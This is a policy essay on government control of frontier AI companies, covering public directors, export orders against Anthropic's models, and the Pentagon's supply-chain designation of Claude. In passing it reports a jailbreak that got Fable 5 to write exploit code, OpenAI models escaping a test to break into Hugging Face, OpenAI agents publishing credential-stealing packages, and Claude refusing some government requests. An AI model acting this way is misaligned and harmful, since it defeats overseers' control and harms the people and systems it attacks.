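The simplest explanation for the small effects, according to Jäger and Schoefer's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026), is that shareholders' directors can always outvote workers' directors. Jäger and Schoefer also think that many European workers already influence their employers informally, and that unions and labor laws deal with many of the same problems. They report similar results from France, where relations between workers and managers are more hostile.

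Most votes on German supervisory boards are unanimous. This could mean that worker directors give in, or that managers change their proposals beforehand to win their support. The wage results suggest that workers seldom won much on pay, but supervisory boards don't set most wages. The board of an AI company could vote directly on a release, so the German results are weaker evidence about release decisions.

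A 1991 Finnish law gave workers the right to representation at companies with at least 150 employees. Companies and workers negotiated the details, and often agreed to share information without giving workers much formal power. Wages rose slightly and productivity rose more. These results suggest that access to information can be useful even without many votes, which strengthens the case for observers.

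### Norway's oil shares

In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier warn that Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns substantial stakes in oil companies but does not seem to have made them greener. They write that Norway's dependence on those companies has instead held back its climate policy.

The first claim is probably right, but the fund is a poor test of what an owner with real power could do. Prospect reported that it manages well over $2 trillion and owns more than 2% of all European shares. Its stake in each company is small, though, and its rules forbid it to hold more than 10% of the votes in any one company. In 2024 the fund voted against re-electing ExxonMobil's lead independent director because the company had sued climate activists who owned its shares, but other shareholders re-elected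 him by a wide margin.

The fund invests only outside Norway, so it owns no shares in Equinor, the country's largest oil company. The state owns 67% of Equinor directly, enough to choose the shareholders' representatives on the body that elects the board. Government policy is that ministers and civil servants don't serve as directors. If the government wanted Equinor to drill less, it could choose representatives who would elect a board that agreed.

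The Norwegian government has seldom tried to steer the oil company Equinor. Around 2010, when the company was called Statoil, environmental groups asked shareholders to pull it out of Canada's oil sands, where extraction causes heavy pollution. The government voted against the proposal and treated the matter as a business decision for the board. In 2025 Equinor cut its planned spending on renewable energy by about half and raised its target for oil and gas production, and the government did not replace the board.

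Equinor therefore shows how a government behaves when it controls a company but also wants the money it makes. Norway has an owner-regulator conflict because it issues drilling licenses and sets environmental rules, but also profits when Equinor's share price rises. Prospect notes that Norway still aims to develop its oil and gas industry and issues licenses in the Arctic.

Sanders and Schneier's second claim, however, attributes the problem to the wrong shares. Norway depends on oil mainly because it taxes profits from its oil fields at 78% and owns part of many of them. It would have much the same reason to keep drilling if its wealth fund sold all its oil shares. A government that relied on a large cash tax on AI companies could become dependent on them in a similar way.

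### Christopher Stone's public directors

In *Where the Law Ends* (1975), the American law professor Christopher Stone made the fullest argument for putting public directors on company boards. He thought laws and fines often failed to control large companies. Lawmakers usually learn about a new danger after the companies do, and the companies help write the rules because they have the best information. A fine may cost shareholders money without changing the habits of the engineer or manager who caused the harm.

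Stone wanted the law to change how companies made decisions, and proposed two kinds of public director. A federal body would help choose general public directors for the largest companies. These directors would have their own staff and wide access to records, and would spend much of their working time at the company. They wouldn't represent any one group. Their main job would be to check that the company obeyed the law and that bad news reached the people at the top.

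A special public director would deal with one problem. A court could send one to a company that kept breaking the law, and an agency could send one to an industry with a danger that nobody yet knew how to regulate. At a chemical company that kept polluting a river, for example, the director might find out who measured the waste and why nobody had acted on the results. The director could then make sure the measurements reached someone with the power to shut down the plant.

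Skeptics asked whom such directors would answer to. Suppose a plant pollutes a town but also employs half of its people. A director told to serve "the public interest" could vote either way on closing it, and neither the workers nor their neighbors could remove that director. Managers might also make the important decisions before board meetings, or win the director over through years of friendly contact. And if officials already know what they want from a company, they can instead write a rule that also applies to every competitor.

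Stone's best answer is that officials often don't yet know which dangers to regulate. A rule can limit a pollutant that scientists understand, but it takes someone inside the company to notice a danger that nobody has identified. How useful public directors would be at AI companies therefore depends partly on how much regulators can learn from outside.

Congress never adopted Stone's general scheme, but the historical cases give some idea of how its parts might work. Union Pacific's government directors had much of the access Stone wanted, but it was not enough when their colleagues were profiting from the fraud and one of the government directors joined in. Comsat's appointees resembled general public directors but lacked the staff, time and a clear job. The Treasury's bank directors most resembled special public directors, since each joined a troubled company with a measurable problem.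 They have the best record of the three.

Courts have also used something like Stone's special directors. In 1974 the toymaker Mattel, which had published false accounts, agreed to a court order requiring a majority of outside directors acceptable to the federal securities regulator.

### What carries over to AI companies

Congress could copy the banks' rule by making government-appointed directors the penalty for a specific failure. For example, a company that twice released a model without filing required test results might have to accept two such directors. Managers would know exactly how to avoid this, as the banks did. A vague trigger, such as "irresponsible conduct", would be less effective because managers couldn't tell when they were close to it.

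The threat also depends on managers not wanting government directors. Bank executives had reason to fear for their pay and their freedom to run the bank. AI companies already invite former officials onto their boards, and might welcome a government director who brought contacts in Washington and asked few questions.

The Treasury hired search firms to find experienced bankers, but still filled seats at only a tenth of the eligible banks. There are few frontier AI companies, so the government would need far fewer directors, but finding good ones without conflicts of interest would be difficult. People who can judge a model's safety tests have often worked for one of these companies and may still own its shares. Making them sell those shares would avoid a conflict like James Brooks's, though it might put off some of the best candidates.

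Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac suggest that government directors can create a risk that has little to do with how they vote. If lenders took a government director as a sign that Washington would rescue an AI company, they might lend to it more cheaply. Cheap loans could encourage a company with computing commitments as large as Anthropic's to take on even more. A law creating the seats could include a statement, similar to the one on Fannie Mae's bonds, that the government does not guarantee the company's debts, but investors may not believe it.

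The bank and German studies measured results that build up over years, such as bad loans and wages. Such measures could easily miss the main benefit of a safety director, who might agree with the other directors for five years and then persuade them to stop one dangerous release. The closest existing case is ByteDance, which develops AI models and has a state-chosen director at a Chinese subsidiary, but the effect of that seat is hard to isolate.

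## Regulation and government orders

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, and by midnight it had switched off its two newest models for every customer worldwide. The department's officials did not have to persuade anyone, whereas a government director who wants to delay a release has to win over a majority of the board.

That letter was an order to one company. Governments also make general rules, which apply to every company that fits a description, and requests, which have no legal force.

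| | What refusal can cost | How a company can resist |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | A fine or a court order, usually after an investigation | Lobby against it, challenge it in court, read it narrowly or leave the market |
| Order to one company | Penalties that can apply at once | Sue, or comply and negotiate |
| Request | Nothing in law, but officials may retaliate | Refuse, bargain or complain publicly |

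Companies usually have months to prepare for a general rule, but an order can take effect the day it arrives. A request relies on informal influence, and managers may comply because they fear an order will follow.

### The Mythos request

Anthropic announced Mythos in early April 2026. The model can find and exploit software flaws without human help, so Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release. The company gave access to about 50 organizations, which tested the model on their own systems under Project Glasswing. The White House objected to Anthropic's plan to add about 70 more, as The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported at the end of April.

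Officials were worried about misuse, and had some reason to be, because unauthorized users had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. They also worried that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve 120 organizations without slowing the model down for government users, including the National Security Agency (NSA). This second concern was about protecting the government's own supply and had little to do with public safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

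The objection had no known legal basis, so Anthropic could have gone ahead. But it was trying to repair relations with the administration after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and it kept negotiating. On June 9 it released a successor, Mythos 5, to only a small number of Glasswing partners. At the end of June the company was still working with the government on access for the rest. It is hard to know how much of this caution came from the White House, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos before any official objected.

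### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 on the same day as Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards and was open to the public. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

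David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also gives Anthropic's account, which is that the trick was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent the June 12 letter. It required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. It disagreed with the order but complied within hours. A deliberate violation of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, so the company could hardly defy the order openly.

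The department had used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a license to export something. Officials had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a legal analysis site. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The procedure is fast because it skips public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, later told Congress that the procedure also didn't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026).

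### Is using a model an export?

The order's weak point is whether using a model online counts as receiving an export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only answers to questions, while the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay on computers that Anthropic controls.

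Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling this a release would stretch the term considerably. The department decided in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Officials could answer that a foreign company can train its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions, which is known as distillation. But engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the export rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

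Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The rules cover information necessary to develop controlled items, and some of Fable's answers might contain such information about cyberweapons. But the order banned all foreign use, including requests for recipes. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members doubted existing law covered it.

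Anthropic did not take these arguments to court, but a company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, a week before the government lifted the controls. Such lawsuits are difficult because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual law on court review of federal agencies. A challenger has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

### What the order achieved

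Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company changed to get its models back. The company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, although it also stops more harmless coding requests. It promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also promised staff and computing power for government tests, and quick warnings about serious misuse.

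On June 26 the government let a list of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. The terms, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, also covered those organizations' foreign employees. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick warned the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments.

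The order probably did little to stop hackers from using this trick. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but outsiders could check it because the company named the models and several were publicly available. The order was much more successful as leverage, since officials obtained promises in 18 days about models that Anthropic had not yet built.

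### The GPT-5.6 delay

While Fable was offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to start with a small group of government-approved partners, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25. The next day OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI sent officials the names of possible customers and the officials gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

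No law required any of this, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, the company also argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users.

OpenAI still had good reason to agree. Anthropic had reportedly refused a request two weeks earlier and lost its best products, so OpenAI had little reason to doubt that officials would act on a threat. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

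Over the next two weeks, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, ran more tests, and OpenAI kept engineers in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying that companies decide when to release a model and don't need permission. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9.

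Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a back and forth with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The delay lasted 13 days, and OpenAI had already planned two more weeks of safety testing before the full launch, so the delay probably harmed OpenAI much less than the Fable order harmed Anthropic.

### The cybersecurity executive order

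The administration had been trying to set up a more regular process since the spring. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, but he postponed it when some company heads were already flying to Washington for the ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) attributes the delay to a call that morning in which Sacks warned Trump that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. Trump signed the order on June 2, a week before Fable's release.

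*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

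The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license. The White House has cited the order as proof that companies don't need permission to release a model, but that clause doesn't forbid officials to use their powers under other laws, and a later clause expressly preserves those powers. The Commerce Department could therefore demand a license for Fable ten days later without violating the order.

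### A testing process the public cannot read

On August 4 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to the voluntary framework at a White House meeting. The administration decided not to publish it, and it was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes part of Washington's private AI framework, based on people familiar with the talks and other news reports. The framework covers closed models, which people can use but not download, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though neither of these last two criteria is clearly defined. Companies submit a nearly finished version of the model, and officials from several agencies have up to 30 days to review it.

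During the review, the developer must reportedly keep the model in a high-security environment and limit employees' access to it. This could change how companies work, because they often use new models internally before releasing them. Internal use can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an unreleased OpenAI model did much of the damage.

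The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers avoid the delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The apparent exemption also covers the Chinese models that most worry U.S. officials. A 30-day review would do little about a Chinese model that was already online, but it could catch a dangerous American open-weight model before anyone downloaded it.

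The government also has few people to do the testing. CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million but needs $84 million a year to carry out the tasks in Trump's AI plan, according to an estimate cited in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Its agreements with developers give it good access. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote in May that companies often provide models with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do. But with such a small budget, officials will often have to rely on a company's own engineers to explain the results.

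### What the frontier-AI laws require

General rules for frontier AI mostly require companies to publish their safety plans and report accidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders bill. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act is similar, but its duties do not begin until January 2027.

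The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by simulating attacks, to reduce the risks they find, and to protect the models from theft. The European Commission has the legal power to restrict a model or order a company to withdraw it from the European market, which is roughly what the Commerce Department did to Fable.

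| | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, California's maximum fine equals about ten minutes of revenue, and the European maximum of $1.5 billion equals 11 days. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so companies don't yet know how willing it is to do so.

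### Have the laws changed what companies do?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the European Commission's AI Office, but it may not have had to, according to LawAI's legal analysis *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to deaths, serious harm to property or similar damage, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed also include serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document is legally binding.

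In another incident, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report it. A company can therefore resist a vague rule by reading it narrowly. It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. LawAI thinks the Hugging Face break-in came under the Act mainly because GPT-5.6, which OpenAI sold to the public, had taken part alongside the unreleased model.

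California's law might not have required a report of the break-in. Developers must report four kinds of incident. Losing control of a model and having one stolen count only if someone is killed or injured. The third kind is a disaster that kills or seriously injures 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that escapes from a test and attacks another company's computers can fall outside all four. LawAI recommends that developers report such events whether or not anyone is hurt.

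SB 53 has had some effect on what AI companies publish, but there is much weaker evidence that it has made any model safer. Anthropic, for example, published a compliance plan in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. But it had voluntarily published a safety policy since 2023, and several competitors had later done the same. For these companies, the law's main effect is that they can no longer quietly drop their policies, which is useful if competition gets fiercer.

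### Can Washington cancel the state laws?

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, a rule called preemption. Trump has been trying to use preemption against state AI rules since December 2025, when he signed an executive order on the subject. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes the June cybersecurity order as building on the December one. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the president needs either an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

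As of June 2026 he was pursuing both. The Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and members of both parties had circulated a draft bill that would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Axios reported in July that Congress had not passed any comprehensive AI safety law.

States have continued to regulate AI. In early July, Illinois became the first to require outside audits of AI models (Bailey, 2026, *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*). California's governor has told state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53, including a broader definition of the incidents that developers must report. Companies still have to comply with state laws that the federal government may eventually override.

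### The case for fast orders

Legislatures are slow, and a dangerous model can do a lot of damage in a week. The Commerce Department acted three days after Anthropic released Fable, over a weakness that no lawmaker could have described in advance. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues from an export lawyer's point of view that if officials believe foreign hackers could get around a model's safeguards, they should stop access first and settle the technical argument later. If the Amazon researchers' method had been as serious as officials feared, waiting for a hearing would have been reckless.

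Fable's sudden withdrawal also shows the harm a mistaken order can do. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. They lost access because of a demonstration that, by Anthropic's account, much weaker models could match. The company argued that if officials withdrew every model with such a flaw, hardly anyone could release a new one. Officials had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, so it couldn't respond properly before the order took effect.

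The order was also poorly suited to its target. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a chip with a serial number that inspectors can track. In trying to keep out foreign users, officials also cut off American ones.

### Licensing without a statute

Critics from across the political spectrum object that the government is now licensing AI models without a law authorizing it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, calls it an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Under an ordinary licensing law, a company can read the conditions, demand reasons for a refusal and appeal the decision. OpenAI could do none of these things when it waited for officials to approve its customers.

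The government reportedly had no plans to extend Fable's controls to other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. Pete Hegseth, whose department was fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order. Neither fact proves that officials acted out of spite, and Kessler testified that they had assessed the risk. But when officials keep their reasons secret, outsiders can't tell whether they acted out of spite or concern for safety.

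Foreign customers also noticed the US government's power over the models, which some European lawmakers called a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. Each time the government uses this power, it gives foreign buyers a reason to choose products that it can't switch off.

A statute could let officials act nearly as quickly. In March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in the United States three days after a second fatal crash, under a law that allows emergency orders and lets courts review them. A similar law for AI could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to publish their reasons within days. The order would lapse unless they proved their case. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent law. A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give oversight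 to a civilian-led federal body.

Such a law wouldn't remove informal pressure. Officials could still make a private request and hint at an emergency order. But a company would have more reason to refuse if it knew that officials would soon have to defend any such order in public.

### Banning superintelligence

The most drastic general rule before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) objects that the bill would cover systems already in use.

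A ban on superintelligence gives companies much less to bargain over than a testing rule does, because better safeguards would not make a forbidden system legal. A ban also depends heavily on definitions, because lawmakers have to prohibit the system before anyone has built it and must guess which earlier abilities lead to it. A list of banned abilities that is too broad would outlaw useful products, while a company could get around one that is too narrow by reaching superintelligence through a route that isn't listed.

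Like the Sanders bill on public shares, the bill will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first. In November Casar named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress. It would prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Inspectors would have trouble enforcing the ban because AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. They would have to decide how much human involvement separates a programmer using a powerful tool from an AI improving itself.

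## Government contracts

Officials can use contracts to ask AI companies for things that no law requires, because a contract term, unlike a regulation, binds only the companies that sign it. A company that refuses normally loses only the sale. But when Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its model in February 2026, the Trump administration tried to cut it off from every federal agency and every military supplier.

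### Four ways a buyer shapes a supplier

The simplest way for a government to gain leverage through contracts is to buy a large share of what an industry sells. In the early 1960s, the Apollo space program and the Minuteman missile program bought most of the integrated circuits that American companies made, so manufacturers worked hard to meet the programs' reliability standards. No government buys close to that share of AI today.

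A buyer can also set requirements in the contract. For example, it might require the supplier to report security breaches within a day, or bar the supplier from limiting how the buyer uses the product.

Eligibility rules decide which companies can compete for a contract. For example, American agencies generally use only cloud services that have passed a security review called FedRAMP. Companies spend a lot of money to pass the review because doing so opens the whole federal market to them.

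The government can exclude a specific company from its contracts. The ordinary form of exclusion is debarment, which agencies use against companies that have committed fraud or performed badly. The company usually gets notice and a chance to respond, and the ban normally lasts no more than three years. Other contractors can still buy a debarred company's off-the-shelf products.

### Why exclusion can cost more than the contract

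Suppose an engineering firm earns $300 million a year from the Pentagon and pays $2 million a year for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. If the Pentagon tells its contractors to stop using Claude, the firm will probably switch to another model rather than risk its Pentagon income, even if its lawyers think the order is illegal. Thousands of other contractors would reason the same way, so Anthropic could lose customers who had no complaint about it.

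The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was small relative to the company's revenue. In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. By February 2026 its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so losing the contract would have cost it about 0.7% of that.

Anthropic estimated that a full ban on business with federal agencies and defense contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Even $2 billion would be 20 times what the contract could pay in a year and about 14% of the company's revenue. Anthropic had an incentive to estimate high because it was asking a judge for protection, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate.

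The dispute began to hurt Anthropic's business before any court ruled. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, which paid Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which was not involved in the dispute.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its public ones and allowed work such as analyzing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and fires without a human decision.

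In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its limits and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

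Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that the law had not caught up with AI. For example, the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. No team of analysts could read all of those records, but AI could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. His reason for the limit on autonomous weapons was that Claude still made mistakes, and a mistake by such a weapon could kill the wrong people.

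The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights. It also worried that a commander facing incoming missiles couldn't wait for Anthropic to approve an exception. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company for that permission.

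Both sides had a point. A manufacturer knows the limits of its product, and an aircraft maker can specify a maximum load without controversy. But a ban on mass surveillance is a judgment about policy as well as reliability, and voters didn't elect Amodei to make it. On the other hand, an "any lawful use" term lets the government interpret the law for itself, often in secret. Congress could settle the question by banning or permitting these uses for every supplier, but it hasn't.

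### A threat to ban Claude or to commandeer it

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without Anthropic's limits on its use.

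The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them before other customers' orders. Officials often use it to get weapons parts delivered sooner, but it is much less clear that they could use it to rewrite a supplier's terms. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have replied that the policy was a special condition aimed at the military. No court had to decide, because the administration never carried out its threat to use the act against Anthropic.

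The two threats were hard to reconcile, because a supply-chain designation implies that a product is too dangerous to use, while invoking the Defense Production Act implies that the government needs it. Hegseth made both threats in one meeting, which suggested that he mainly wanted Anthropic to sign, and Anthropic's lawyers later used this against the government.

### The ban

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

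Read literally, Hegseth's order covered Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the military and supply Anthropic with computing power. If they had obeyed it, Anthropic would have struggled to run Claude for anyone.

The formal designation, dated March 3, was narrower. It barred Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but contractors could still use Claude in the rest of their business. Unlike an ordinary debarment, it had no end date, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its petition to a federal appeals court.

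The Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic when the company received the designation on March 4. That day, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Officials from several agencies later worked with Anthropic on how to use Mythos.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Congress had assigned challenges under the newer one to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one there and one in the federal district court in San Francisco. The laws differ in a few words that proved very important.

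| | 2010 law (Section 3252) | 2018 law (Section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions to or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions to, extract data from or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Which court ruled | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Anthropic won on August 27, 2026 | The government won on September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |

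On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the 2010 law. Lin wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with the military during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

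### Why Anthropic won in San Francisco

In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government's original case rested largely on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The model did not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested every new version before using it. The government did not dispute this evidence.

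The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the lawyers had conceded Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. The remaining difference was that officials didn't trust Anthropic, and the reason they gave was mainly its public criticism. Lin therefore found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech.

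Lin also found that Hegseth had ignored safeguards in the 2010 law. Hegseth told Congress that no milder measure would work but never discussed any. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it instead while he was leading the contract talks.

### Why the government won in Washington

The D.C. Circuit read the 2018 law more broadly in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once. In one instance, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its requests. Lin had regarded the same incident as minor because Anthropic quickly helped to fix it.

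Katsas also cited a dispute about a military operation abroad. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in it, and Michael said this raised doubts about whether the software would keep working. Media reports linked the question to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

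The majority considered Anthropic's good intentions irrelevant. The opinion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), says the definition of a supply-chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic might be unable to switch off an installed model, but thought it could still shape the new versions the military would eventually need.

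Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", so it should mean something deceptive, not a restriction that a supplier openly writes into its contract. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words described a different kind of threat.

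Henderson's reading of the law makes more sense than the majority's. Every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading, any of them could count as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon could then choose which ones to exclude after a disagreement. Anthropic called this "virtually unchecked power" in its request for a rehearing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The majority's best answer is that the military has to rely on these models in combat and can't wait for proof that a supplier will interfere.

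### Where the cases stand

By December 2026 each side had won one case:

- **San Francisco.** Lin's August ruling rejects the government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to military suppliers and the designation under the 2010 law. The government's appeal against the March injunction had been on hold while the D.C. Circuit decided its case.
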